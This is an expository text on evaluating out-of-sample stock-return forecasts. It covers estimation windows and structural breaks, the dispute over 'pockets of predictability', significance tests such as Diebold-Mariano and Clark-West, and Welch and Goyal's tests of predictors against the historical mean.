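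These results assume that the predictor is unrelated to the shocks to returns at every date, past and future. Pesaran and Timmermann call this assumption unrealistic in many applications, and valuation ratios clearly violate it.

### When the date of the break is unknown

In practice forecasters don't know the size or date of a break, so Pesaran and Timmermann compared several methods that need neither, running 5,000 simulations for each case. One method estimates the date of the last break and uses only the data after it. Another, cross-validation, tries many starting dates for the window and keeps the one that gave the most accurate forecasts in the last quarter of the sample. A third averages the forecasts from all the windows with equal weights.

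The table shows the MSE of each method relative to that of an expanding window. Each sample has 100 observations, and any break comes halfway through. Slope breaks raise the coefficient on a predictor from 1 to 1.5 or 2.

| What changes | Estimated break date | Cross-validation | Average over windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.017 | 1.032 | 1.030 |
| Slope, by a little | 0.862 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
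| Slope, by a lot | 0.487 | 0.493 | 0.546 |
| Volatility, which rises fourfold | 1.104 | 1.033 | 1.039 |

Estimating the date of a break works best when the break is large enough to detect. When the break is small, the estimated date is unreliable, and averaging over windows is more accurate. In one set of simulations with a small break after observation 25, the average estimated date was observation 16. Pesaran and Timmermann also tried their formula for the best share of old data with an estimated break date and size. It usually did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because the estimates were so poor.

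Forecasts of stock returns do not show the 50% gains found in the simulation. The simulated series was highly predictable, so a change in its slope was easy to detect. For the equity premium, nearly every plausible break is small relative to the noise, which favours a long window or an average over several windows.

### The window and the split

The estimation window determines which observations the forecaster uses for each forecast, while the split between the starting sample and the test period determines which forecasts the researcher scores. With an expanding window, starting the test period later leaves the remaining forecasts unchanged. In Clark and McCracken's rolling and fixed schemes, a later start also changes the remaining forecasts, because R is both the length of the starting sample and the number of observations used for each forecast.

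Welch and Goyal started their forecasts either after 20 years of data or in 1965, which changed only the split between the estimation and evaluation periods. In a further test, they discarded all data before 1927, even for estimation, which also changed the estimation window.

Reporting all three results is a check on robustness. Clark and McCracken did something similar in earlier work on data from 1958 to 2004, with separate tests for 1977 to 1989 and 1990 to 2003. Trying several splits and reporting only the most favourable is misleading.

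Suppose a useless predictor has a 5% chance of passing a test. A researcher runs the test on the whole test period and again on the second half, then reports the better result. The two results are correlated because both include the second-half forecasts, but the chance that the predictor passes still rises to about 8%. To bring it back to 5%, the researcher would have to raise the threshold from 1.64 to about 1.88 standard errors.

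The distortion grows as a researcher tries more splits. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, analyse what happens when a researcher chooses the split. Their 2011 draft reports that this can more than triple the rate at which conventional tests reject equal accuracy, so a nominal error rate of 5% could become more than 15%. False successes are most likely when the test period is short. One reason is that moving the start by five years hardly changes a 60-year test but replaces half of the evidence in a ten-year test, so trying several short test periods gives a researcher many nearly separate chances of a false success.

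Hansen and Timmermann find that tests are also most likely to detect a predictor that works when the test period is long, which favours starting it early. They propose a test statistic that remains valid when the researcher has considered many ways of splitting the sample into estimation and test periods. Their applications to stock returns and inflation show that the result can depend critically on the split.

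*Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, by Inoue and Rossi, addresses the same problem for estimation windows. A researcher who tries only one window may miss a predictor that would have worked with another, but picking the best of many windows is likely to produce success by chance. Inoue and Rossi evaluate forecasts over a wide range of window sizes together and apply their tests to exchange rate models.

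Such corrections compare the best of many results with the best that chance would produce in that many tries, rather than with what chance would produce in a single try. They only work if the researcher discloses the whole search. For an expanding window, readers can do part of the checking from the running plot, without a formal test.

### Letting recent accuracy choose the window

The right window may also change over time. Capponi and colleagues propose choosing the window and the type of model together every month. Their procedure is based on a bound they prove for a model's forecast error, excluding the unpredictable part. The bound is the sum of the error from using too simple a model, the estimation noise, and the largest difference between today's distribution of the data and the distribution at any date in the window.

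In one example of a linear relationship that drifts steadily, the window that minimizes the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the speed of drift, so quadrupling the speed halves the window. A flexible model needs more data to control its noise, so it is more exposed to change. Some machine-learning forecasts of the market nevertheless use training windows of only 12 months.

The procedure, called ATOMS (Adaptive Tournament Model Selection), works as follows:

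1. Each month, train a set of linear models and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Use windows from one month to the whole history, and hold back a fifth of the trading days.
2. Compare the models two at a time by their squared errors on the days held back. For each pair, choose how many months of those days to look at.
3. Pick one model at random and compare it with all the others. Keep only the models that beat it, and repeat. If none beats it, use it for the next forecast.

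The main innovation of ATOMS is choosing how many months to look back. Looking back further makes the comparison less noisy, but older data may favour a model that suited different conditions. ATOMS estimates the noise from the variation in the errors. It detects outdated data by checking whether the comparison differs from that over any shorter period by more than noise can explain. It then picks the period with the lowest sum of estimated noise and estimated bias from outdated data.

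Capponi and colleagues tested the procedure on 17 portfolios of US industries from January 1990 to November 2016, with 129 predictors. They compared it with versions that always look back over the same number of months. All versions choose from the same kinds of models and the same training windows, so the comparison isolates the adaptive look-back. The table shows the average out-of-sample R² across industries:

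| Look-back | Whole period | June–October 1990 | May–October 2001 | November 2007–June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive (ATOMS) | 4.9% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 4.1% |
| 32 months | 2.2% | 0.9% | 9.6% | −0.1% |
| 128 months | 4.1% | −3.1% | 12.3% | 3.5% |
| All history | 4.3% | −3.1% | 11.7% | 3.9% |

ATOMS had the highest score in every column. Among the fixed look-back windows, the shortest did best in 1990, the middle one in 2001 and the longest in the financial crisis, so no simple rule such as "use recent data in a recession" would have worked. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a long window can help in a crisis because it includes earlier crises.

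The gain is modest. Raising the R² from 4.3% to 4.9% lowers the RMSE by about 0.3%, and the monthly Sharpe ratio of a portfolio built on the forecasts rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The most striking result, for 1990, comes from five months of data on industries whose returns tend to move together. The scores use a forecast of zero as the benchmark, so they don't show that ATOMS beats the historical mean.

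### Pockets of predictability

Another response to change is to use a model only when it seems to work. In *Pockets of Predictability* (2023), Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann argue that US stock returns are predictable in short periods, which they call pockets, separated by long stretches with no predictability. If an investor can recognize a pocket while it lasts, a predictor that fails on average could still be useful.

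Their method has two stages, both using daily data. The first forecasts the next return from a variable such as the Treasury-bill rate, using a regression over roughly the last two and a half years that gives recent days more weight. The second takes the daily difference in squared errors, as in the running plot, and fits a local trend to it over about a year. A day belongs to a pocket when the trend predicts a positive difference, which means the regression has recently been more accurate than the mean.

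Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate the study and found that its code did not match the method it described. The code used a two-sided window, which includes data from both before and after a given date. They write that correcting the error invalidates most of the study's conclusions, and that pockets, if they exist, offer little help in forecasting the market.

In *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) concede the error and trace it to the second stage, which used a two-sided window to decide whether a day lies in a pocket. The return forecasts used only past data. The error still invalidates the test, because a day could count as part of a pocket when the regression was accurate on that day and in the following months, so high accuracy inside pockets was partly true by construction. The replication therefore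 undermines the claim that investors could have found the pockets in real time. It leaves open whether predictability varies over time, which researchers can also study in hindsight.

With the corrected code, many short pockets appear, some lasting a single day, and the evidence of predictability becomes much weaker and often disappears. Farmer and colleagues attribute this to noisy forecasts and propose a revised method that trims extreme forecasts and shrinks the rest towards zero, giving zero two thirds of the weight. The method also replaces the local trend in the second stage with a local average and ignores pockets shorter than 21 trading days.

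After these changes, pockets cover 27% to 32% of the sample, depending on the predictor. Inside them, forecasts from the Treasury-bill rate and the gap between long and short interest rates are significantly better than the historical mean at the 5% level. No predictor helps outside the pockets. Trading on the forecasts yields an alpha (the return not explained by exposure to the market) of 2.7% to 5.5% a year before trading costs. The results hold for several window lengths but weaken when the second stage uses only the previous six months of data.

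Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), the replicators, responded in *The Devil in the Details* by testing how much these results depend on nine choices in the revised method, such as how much to trim and how long a pocket must last. They ran all 19,440 combinations of the alternatives they considered. Most did not forecast significantly better than the historical mean, and the revised method was among the best of all the combinations.

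A single change to the method can alter the result a great deal. One strategy that combines the four predictors has an alpha of 4.51% a year under the revised method. Restoring the local trend from the 2023 article reduces the alpha to 1.65%, although Farmer and colleagues had described leaving out the trend as unimportant. Pulling the forecasts towards the historical mean instead of zero reduces it to 1.05%.

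The count of 19,440 is less decisive than it sounds, because the combinations are not independent tests. Three quarters of them include at least one of the two most damaging changes, the local trend and the pull towards the historical mean, so a large share of failures was likely once those two mattered. However, Farmer and colleagues had used the trend in the original article and the pull towards the mean in an earlier draft of their reply, so neither is an odd choice designed to make the method fail.

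The stronger objection is that Farmer and colleagues revised the method after learning that the corrected version performed poorly, and tested the revision on the same returns. Even if each forecast uses only past data, the choice of method does not, which is the same problem as choosing a split after seeing the results. Cakici and colleagues also find that typical alphas were close to zero from 1990 to 2016, and that with trading costs of 0.1% no strategy had a significant alpha in those years.

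The thesis *Daily Returns Predictability* extends the data to 2024 and again finds fewer and longer pockets with the two-sided window than with a classification that uses only past data. The predictors also explain more of the returns inside the two-sided pockets.

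## When is a difference in RMSE more than chance?

Even if two forecasting methods are equally good, one will almost always have a lower RMSE over a finite test period. A significance test compares the difference in RMSE with the differences that chance alone would produce. The usual tests use the difference in MSE, which has the same sign.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, proposed the test from which most later work starts. For each forecast, the researcher computes

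d(t) = squared error of the historical mean − squared error of the model

These are the differences that the running plot adds up. Their average, d̄, is the difference in MSE, and the test statistic is

DM = d̄ ÷ standard error of d̄

If the two methods are equally accurate on average and the test period is long, DM approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. A researcher who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the model is more accurate than the historical mean therefore requires DM to exceed this critical value.

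In the example with three forecasts, the differences are 12, 35.64 and −17, with an average of 10.21 and a standard deviation of 26.4. The standard error is therefore 26.4/√3 = 15.2, and the statistic is 10.21/15.2 = 0.67. Three forecasts are too few to support a conclusion, so the example only illustrates the arithmetic.

The published version, *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995), allows many measures of accuracy besides squared error. The forecast errors may be biased, autocorrelated, or correlated between the two methods. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, reduces the requirements to one assumption, that the differences d(t) have a constant mean and variance and that the correlation between any two of them depends only on how far apart they are. The forecasts can be survey answers or expert judgments as well as model output.

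### Getting the standard error right

The standard error in the example is calculated as if the differences were uncorrelated. If they are positively autocorrelated, a method that did well this month will probably do well next month, so each new forecast adds less information. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further month, then in a long test the variance of the average difference is three times as large as it would be for uncorrelated differences, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large.

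To allow for this, researchers replace the ordinary variance with the long-run variance:

long-run variance = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j periods apart. The standard error of d̄ is √(long-run variance / P), where P is the number of forecasts. For forecasts h periods ahead, Diebold and Mariano included covariances up to h − 1 periods apart, because outcomes that close together overlap. For forecasts one month ahead, no covariances are included and the long-run variance is γ₀.

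When the variance estimate includes several covariances, it can be negative, and then there is no standard error. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that this can happen frequently for forecasts several periods ahead. Giving covariances at longer lags gradually smaller weights prevents it.

David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction for short tests in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

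√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) ÷ P]

and takes the critical value from the t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal. For forecasts one period ahead, the factor is √((P − 1)/P), which has the same effect as dividing by P − 1 instead of P when computing the variance. The 0.67 in the example already includes it, but the 5% critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.92. With 60 forecasts made 12 months ahead, the factor lowers the statistic by 19%.

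Even the corrected test can reject equal accuracy too easily. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, compare professional forecasts of current US output growth with a forecast of no change, over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original statistic is 2.79 and the corrected one is 2.76, both above the two-sided 5% critical value of about 2. Another version of the test includes covariances up to eight quarters apart and allows for the error in estimating them. Its statistic of 2.26 is below its critical value of about 2.64, so it doesn't reject equal accuracy. When the versions disagree over a short test period, Shin and Schor recommend relying on versions that allow for this error.

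No such adjustment is enough when the differences are very strongly autocorrelated. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, simulated forecasts from two methods, one of which leaves out a variable that affects the outcome. The more slowly that variable moves, the more the differences depend on their own past. The table shows how often a 5% test rejected equal accuracy with 100 forecasts, in one of their versions of the test:

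| Persistence of the omitted variable | Methods equally accurate | One method more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% |
| 0.90 | 25.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.95 | 44.7% | 41.2% |

At a persistence of 0.90, the test rejects slightly more often when the methods are equally accurate than when they are not, so a rejection is not evidence that their accuracy differs.

A naive benchmark's errors can be so persistent that a test does not reject equal accuracy despite a large difference in MSE. Coroneo and Iacone found this when they forecast euro-area inflation for 2010 to 2020 with a simple regression on past inflation and, as benchmarks, a ten-year average and a constant 2%. One quarter ahead, the MSEs were 0.14 for the regression, 0.97 for the average and 1.42 for the constant, yet the test did not reject equal accuracy. This is less of a problem when the historical mean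 is the benchmark for monthly stock returns, because they have little autocorrelation. The main difficulty there is that the model contains the benchmark as a special case.

### Forecasts from estimated coefficients

A model's forecasts depend on coefficients estimated from a finite sample, so slightly different earlier data would have changed the coefficients, the forecasts and d̄. Kenneth West worked out in 1996 how to include this uncertainty in the variance of d̄. Clark and McCracken explain that his formula combines the variance d̄ would have if the coefficients were known, the variance due to estimating them, and the covariance between these two sources of error.

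How much estimation error matters depends on the window. If the test has as many forecasts as the starting sample has observations, the weight on the estimation variance is 0.61 for an expanding window, 0.67 for a rolling window and 1 for a fixed window. A fixed window has the highest weight because every forecast contains the same estimation error, which therefore never averages out.

Researchers can ignore the correction when the test period is short relative to the estimation sample, or when they use squared error both to estimate the coefficients and to score the forecasts. In the second case, least squares estimates the coefficients that minimize expected squared error, and near that minimum a small mistake in the coefficients hardly changes the expected error. Researchers can therefore usually compare two regressions with different predictors using the Diebold-Mariano test without the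 correction.

When the correction matters, making it requires knowledge of the model, the estimation method and the sample, which outsiders often lack. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, avoid the correction by averaging d(t) over many short stretches of the test period, where estimation error has little effect, and testing the most extreme average. They apply the test to a survey of professional forecasters and find that the forecasters mostly beat simple statistical methods in recessions and were about as accurate as those methods at other times.

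### Why the historical mean breaks the test

West's theory requires the variance of d̄ to be positive when the coefficients are known, and a comparison with the historical mean violates this. If the predictor is useless, the true b is zero, so with known coefficients both methods would forecast μ every period. Their errors would be identical, so d(t) would always be zero. Any difference in an actual test comes from estimation error, which disappears as the estimation sample grows. The numerator and denominator of DM then both go to zero, and their ratio does not follow the normal distribution.

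A little algebra shows which way the result is distorted. Let f1 be the historical mean forecast and f2 the model's forecast, with errors e1 and e2. Both errors are measured from the same outcome, so e2 = e1 + (f1 − f2). Squaring this and subtracting it from e1² gives

e1² − e2² = −2·e1·(f1 − f2) − (f1 − f2)²

If the predictor is useless, e1 is unpredictable and the first term averages about zero. The second term is negative whenever the forecasts differ, so the expected difference is negative.

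The shortfall is the familiar cost of estimating the slope, about s²/T with a rolling window of T observations, where s² is the variance of returns when the predictor is useless. The first term has a standard deviation of about 2s²/√T, so with P forecasts the standard error of d̄ is about 2s²/√(T·P). Dividing −s²/T by this puts the centre of the DM statistic at roughly

−½ × √(P/T)

With a 120-month window and 720 forecasts, the test statistic for a useless predictor is centred on −1.2. To pass a 5% test, the statistic must exceed that centre by nearly 2.9 standard errors by chance, instead of 1.645.

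A longer test period makes the test even more conservative. In simulations with a rolling window of 100 observations, Clark and McCracken found that a useless predictor passed a nominal 10% test 9.6% of the time with 10 forecasts, 1.4% with 100 and 0.1% with 300. This also makes the test more likely to miss predictors that do work.

### Statistics with their own critical values

One solution is to keep the comparison of MSEs but work out the correct critical values. Michael McCracken proposed the statistic

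MSE-F = P × (MSE of the historical mean − MSE of the model) ÷ MSE of the model

This equals P × R²/(1 − R²), where R² is the out-of-sample R², so for a given number of forecasts it ranks models in the same order as R² does. In the three-forecast example it is 0.55.

Another approach uses a test of encompassing. Imagine a forecast that goes part of the way from the historical mean to the model:

combined forecast = f1 + w·(f2 − f1)

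The combined forecast (1 − w)·f1 + w·f2 gives weight w to the model's forecast, f2, and the remaining weight to the historical mean, f1. The w that minimizes squared error over the test period is the sum of e1·(f2 − f1) divided by the sum of (f2 − f1)², where e1 is the actual value minus f1. The historical mean encompasses the model if the best w is zero in the long run, meaning that the model's forecast adds nothing useful. Clark and McCracken's ENC-F statistic is the sum of e1·(f2 − f1) divided by the model's MSE. Their ENC-t statistic is the average of the same products divided by its standard error.

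None of these statistics follows a standard distribution when the predictor is useless. The critical values depend on the number of extra predictors, the ratio of P to the starting sample, and whether the window expands or rolls. Published tables cover the simplest cases. For the rest, Clark and McCracken use a bootstrap, which creates artificial data in which the predictor has no power. For forecasts one period ahead against the historical mean, it works as follows:

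1. Compute the average return over the full sample. Fit the predictive regression on the same data and keep its residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by a separate random draw from a standard normal distribution and add the result to the average return. This creates an artificial return series. Leave the predictor as it was.
3. Run the entire out-of-sample test on the artificial returns, re-estimating both methods at every date, and record the statistic.
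4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. For a 10% test, use the value that only 10% of the artificial statistics exceed as the critical value.

The artificial data keep the timing of calm and volatile periods, because each residual stays at its own date. But they lose any link between a shock to returns and later values of the predictor. This link matters for valuation ratios because a rise in share prices lowers the dividend-price ratio. West and Clark instead simulate the predictor along with the return, assuming that the equations for both have the correct form.

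### The Clark-West adjustment

West and Clark also proposed a simpler solution, now usually called the Clark-West test. Since the term −(f1 − f2)² pulls the average difference below zero, they add it back:

adjusted difference = e1² − e2² + (f1 − f2)² = −2·e1·(f1 − f2)

The researcher averages the adjusted differences, divides by the standard error of that average, and compares the result with the normal critical values, 1.282 for a one-sided 10% test and 1.645 for a 5% test. The adjusted difference is twice the product in the encompassing test, so the statistic is the same as ENC-t. The three-forecast example gives:

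| Period | Difference in squared errors | (f1 − f2)² | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 35.64 | 3.24 | 38.88 |
| 3 | −17 | 1 | −16 |
| Average | 10.21 | 2.75 | 12.96 |

The standard error of the adjusted average is 15.9, so the statistic rises from 0.67 to about 0.8.

The adjusted difference is positive whenever the model's forecast is on the same side of the historical mean as the outcome, even if the forecast is much too far from the mean. If the historical mean is 5, the model forecasts 8 and the return is 6, the model has the larger error, and the ordinary difference in squared errors is 1 − 4 = −3. The adjustment adds the squared gap between the two forecasts, which gives −3 + 9 = 6. A high Clark-West statistic is therefore evidence that the predictor contains information, but it doesn't show that the model's forecasts were accurate.

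When a predictor works, the adjusted average overstates the improvement, because the adjustment adds back the whole squared gap between the forecasts, which contains signal as well as noise. With a constant coefficient b, the expected adjusted difference is about 2b²v, where v is the variance of the predictor. This is twice the reduction in MSE available to someone who knew b exactly.

The adjusted statistic isn't exactly normal either, but the normal critical values are close and slightly cautious. West and Clark checked them in 48 simulated designs, some resembling monthly stock returns and others quarterly output growth. These are the median shares of useless predictors that passed:

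| Nominal rate | Adjusted | Unadjusted | Adjusted, bootstrap critical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

In all 48 designs, the adjusted test at the 10% level had a false-success rate between 5% and 10%. In one stock-return design, with a 120-month window and 720 forecasts, the unadjusted difference in MSE averaged −0.24, against a return variance of 18, while the adjusted difference averaged 0.01. The formula s²/T gives an increase in MSE of only 0.15, but the simulated predictor moves slowly, like a dividend-price ratio, which makes its coefficient harder to estimate.

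The adjustment also makes it easier to detect predictors that work, though they are still hard to detect. In a design with 120 months of initial data and 360 forecasts, tests at the 10% level detected a genuine predictor 3% of the time without the adjustment and 19% with it. Simulated or bootstrap critical values raised this to 27% or 28%. West and Clark put the predictor's true R² at about 5%, but the parameters they list imply about 0.2%, which fits the low detection rates much better.

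For a predictor with a true monthly R² of 0.5% and a rolling window of 240 months, the same approximations imply that a researcher needs about 1,000 monthly forecasts, or more than 80 years, for a 50% chance of passing the 5% Clark-West test. So failing the test over 20 or 30 years is weak evidence that a predictor is useless.

### Does the predictor matter, or does the model forecast better?

The null hypothesis of the Clark-West test is that b is zero in the population, meaning in the relationship that unlimited data would reveal. For an investor with 20 years of data, the more practical question is whether a regression estimated on that much data forecasts better than the mean.

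The Clark-West null hypothesis is that the true R² is zero. The null hypothesis of equal accuracy at a given sample size is that the true R² is about 1/T, by the earlier break-even rule, or 0.4% with 240 months. If the true R² is between these values, the predictor has some predictive power, but the historical mean is expected to forecast better.

In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White developed a test of accuracy at a given sample size. It uses the Diebold-Mariano statistic but requires a rolling window of fixed length. Because the window doesn't grow, estimation error never disappears and the variance of d(t) stays above zero, even for nested models. The statistic is then approximately normal if the test period is long enough. The test doesn't cover expanding windows, whose estimation error shrinks over time.

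*Nested Forecast Model Comparisons* (Clark and McCracken, 2012) offers a bootstrap that works for both kinds of window. It resembles the no-predictability bootstrap, but gives the predictor a coefficient just large enough to make the two methods equally accurate at the given sample size. This raises the critical values, because the test requires more than evidence that b isn't zero.

In their earlier survey, Clark and McCracken compared these critical values in simulations based on US inflation, with a rolling window of 100 observations. The table shows how often a predictor passed a nominal 10% test. A "break-even" predictor has some predictive power, but only enough for the larger model to forecast as accurately as the smaller one.

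| Predictor | Number of forecasts | No-predictability bootstrap | Equal-accuracy bootstrap | Normal critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless | 20 | 10.1% | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Useless | 100 | 10.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Useless | 300 | 10.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Break-even | 20 | 15.7% | 9.2% | 10.6% |
| Break-even | 100 | 28.7% | 10.0% | 6.3% |
| Break-even | 300 | 49.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% |

With 300 forecasts, the break-even predictor passes the no-predictability test about half the time. This is correct if the aim is to find out whether the predictor matters, but it would be badly misleading as evidence that the larger model forecasts better. Giacomini and White's theory supports using the normal critical value for the break-even predictor, but that value is too strict in the longer tests here. Clark and McCracken found that 2,000 forecasts raised the pass rate only to 5.2%.

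### Significant with a negative R²

A model can pass the Clark-West test while having a higher MSE than its benchmark. The weight w from the combined forecast explains how. Over any test period,

MSE of the historical mean − MSE of the model = (2w − 1) × average of (f1 − f2)²

The out-of-sample R² is positive only if w is above one half, while the average adjusted difference is positive whenever w is above zero. If w is between zero and one half, the model's forecasts depart from the benchmark in the right direction but by too much, usually because of noise in the coefficients.

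In an example from Clark and West, the benchmark forecasts US output growth from its value in the previous quarter, and the larger model adds four past values of an index of economic activity. They used a rolling window to make 80 forecasts for 1985 to 2004. The larger model had an MSE of 3.93 against 3.89 for the benchmark, so its R² was −1.0%. Yet the Clark-West statistic was 2.07, significant at the 5% level. The figures imply a w of about 0.48, slightly below the value at which the larger model would match the benchmark.

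The evidence is weaker for the dividend-price ratio, which they tested on 492 monthly stock returns from 1964 to 2004:

| Window | MSE, historical mean | MSE, model | Out-of-sample R² | Clark-West statistic | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | 18.91 | 19.14 | −1.2% | 1.17 | 0.33 |
| Rolling | 18.92 | 19.57 | −3.4% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With an expanding window, the statistic is below the normal critical value of 1.282 but above the more exact 10% value in the published tables. A researcher could therefore report some evidence of predictability for a model that was less accurate than the historical mean over the whole comparison. Readers need to see the R² as well as the significance test, because an investor who used the regression would have made larger errors than one who used the historical mean.

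A positive R² can also be due to chance. Clark and McCracken (2012) tested 16 predictors of monthly US stock returns, using data starting in 1954 and forecasts for 1970 to 2002. Only two beat a constant forecast. One was the return on long-term Treasury bonds, with an R² of about 0.5%. If this predictor were useless, a result this good would occur 2.4% of the time, so it probably matters. If the model and the constant were equally accurate at this sample size, the probability would be 17.7%, which is too high to conclude that the model forecasts better. For the other predictor, the cross-sectional premium, which compares the valuations of different kinds of stocks, the corresponding probabilities were 0.1% and 7.1%.

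### Testing many models at once

These probabilities are calculated as if each predictor were the only one tested. The simplest adjustment for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each probability by the number of tests. After correction, the probability under the null hypothesis of no predictability is 1.6% for the cross-sectional premium, which is still significant, but 38% for the Treasury return. Neither predictor comes close to passing the test for better forecasts at this sample size.

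Bonferroni's correction is too strict when predictors resemble one another, as the dividend-price and earnings-price ratios do, because the tests then offer fewer separate chances of success. Halbert White's reality check, from 2000, takes the resemblance into account when it compares the best model with the best that chance would produce:

1. Compute the average difference d̄ for every model and note the highest.
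2. Resample the test period in blocks of dates, using the same dates for all the models, so that their differences keep their correlations.
3. Subtract each model's original d̄ from its resampled average, which makes every model equal to the benchmark by construction, and note the highest result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often the highest resampled result exceeds the highest original one.

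Adding very poor models can weaken the reality check. Step 3 treats them as being as accurate as the benchmark, so their erratic forecasts raise the threshold a good model must pass. Peter Hansen's 2005 version is less sensitive to poor models and better at detecting good ones.

White's and Hansen's tests both rely on West's theory, so they suit non-nested models and are poorly suited to comparisons with the historical mean. In their 2012 simulations, Clark and McCracken examined a single model that truly forecast better than the benchmark. White's kind of resampling detected the improvement in 25% to 57% of cases, while their own equal-accuracy bootstrap detected it in 43% to 82%.

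For a small set of models that all contain the benchmark, Kirstin Hubrich and Kenneth West compute the Clark-West statistic for each model. They then compare the highest statistic with the distribution of the highest of several normal variables. With 16 unrelated predictors, the 5% critical value rises from 1.645 to about 2.7. For two or more models, Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a small random disturbance to the numerator and denominator of the Diebold-Mariano statistic, so the researcher doesn't have to establish beforehand whether the models overlap.

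The model confidence set, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, compares all the methods with each other rather than with a benchmark. The researcher tests whether the methods are equally accurate, drops the worst if they are not, and repeats until the test no longer rejects equal accuracy. At a 90% confidence level, the remaining set contains the best method in about 90% of long samples. If the historical mean is still in the set, the researcher cannot rule it out as the best forecast. When returns are very noisy and the test period is short, the set may contain nearly every method the researcher tried.

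## Which predictors of stock returns have beaten the historical mean?

Few single predictors have beaten the historical mean, and several of those succeeded because of their performance in one short period. Most candidate predictors belong to four groups.

Valuation ratios compare share prices with dividends, earnings or book value (the accounting value of a company's assets minus its debts). When investors demand a high return, they pay less for the same dividends, so a high dividend-price ratio should precede high returns.

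Interest-rate variables include the Treasury-bill rate, the yield on long-term government bonds and the gap between the two, called the term spread. The default spread is the extra yield on lower-rated corporate bonds. These variables move with the business cycle, and the reward investors demand for holding stocks may too.

Measures of corporate issuing are based on the idea that managers sell shares when prices are high, so heavy issuing should precede low returns. Net equity expansion is the value of new shares, minus buybacks and dividends, relative to the value of the market. Percent equity issuing is the share of equity in companies' total issues of equity and debt.

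The macroeconomic ratios include investment relative to the capital stock. Companies invest more when investors require a low return, so a high ratio should precede low stock returns. The ratios also include cay, which Lettau and Ludvigson built from consumption, wealth and income.

### The annual results to 2005

Welch and Goyal tested all these variables the same way, using annual data ending in 2005 and an expanding window. The table shows adjusted R²s. In the first out-of-sample column, the forecasts start after 20 years of data. In the second, they start in 1965. The last column covers only the forecasts for 1976 to 2005.

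| Predictor | Data from | In-sample | Out-of-sample | From 1965 | 1976–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 1872 | 0.49% | −2.06% | −3.69% | −15.14% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1872 | 1.08% | −1.78% | −1.10% | −5.98% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 1921 | 3.20% | −1.72% | −12.71% | −29.31% |
| Investment to capital | 1947 | 6.63% | −1.77% | −1.77% | −18.02% |
| Net equity expansion | 1927 | 8.15% | −5.07% | −6.79% | −8.63% |
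| Percent equity issuing | 1927 | 9.15% | 2.04% | −1.00% | −15.33% |

Percent equity issuing was the only predictor with a positive out-of-sample score over the full test, and its RMSE was 0.30 percentage points a year lower than the historical mean's. None of the interest-rate variables had a significant in-sample fit, and their out-of-sample scores ranged from −2.42% for the term spread to −7.72% for the long-term yield.

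The adjustment for the number of coefficients makes some of these predictors look worse than their raw errors do. For forecasts starting in 1965, the RMSE was lower than the historical mean's by 0.12 percentage points for equity issuing, 0.11 for the earnings-price ratio and 0.07 for the investment-capital ratio. These differences are small compared with the standard deviation of annual returns, which was nearly 16%.

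Results were worse after 1975. Every predictor in the table has a negative score for 1976 to 2005. The in-sample regressions, whose coefficients were estimated in hindsight, also did worse than the mean in those years, scoring −4.80% for the dividend-price ratio and −10.36% for equity issuing. Poor early estimates of the coefficients therefore cannot fully explain the results, though this does not establish how well such tests can detect a real predictor.

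Using more variables did not help. The kitchen-sink regression did worst, with a score of −139%. Welch and Goyal also tried a procedure that each year chose the combination of variables with the lowest total forecast error so far. Its forecasts were far worse than the historical mean, scoring −22.50%, and −43.40% over the last 30 years.

Monthly data gave slightly better results. With data from December 1927 to December 2004 and no restrictions on the forecasts, the term spread scored 0.22%, equity issuing 0.14% and inflation 0.01%. Of the three, only equity issuing also had a significant in-sample fit.

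### The oil shock of 1973 to 1975

The S&P 500 fell 41% during the oil shock, from 108.29 in October 1973 to 63.54 in September 1974, then recovered to 95.19 by June 1975. Several predictors forecast this episode correctly. The episode accounted for more than half of the dividend-price ratio's gain over the historical mean during its best run, from 1937 to 1984, and about half of the investment-capital ratio's gain.

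The overall result for equity issuing depended on this episode. The variable forecast well only in these years of the test, because companies bought back shares profitably at the time. Net equity expansion, which measures issuing relative to the size of the market, had no such success and finished with a negative score.

Whether to discount the episode is a matter of judgment. Welch and Goyal point out that the good years were consecutive and came from one unusual event, so they are closer to one success than three. But investors want a predictor that works in a crash, and nobody could have known beforehand which years to leave out. The stronger objection is that no predictor did well in the next 30 years.

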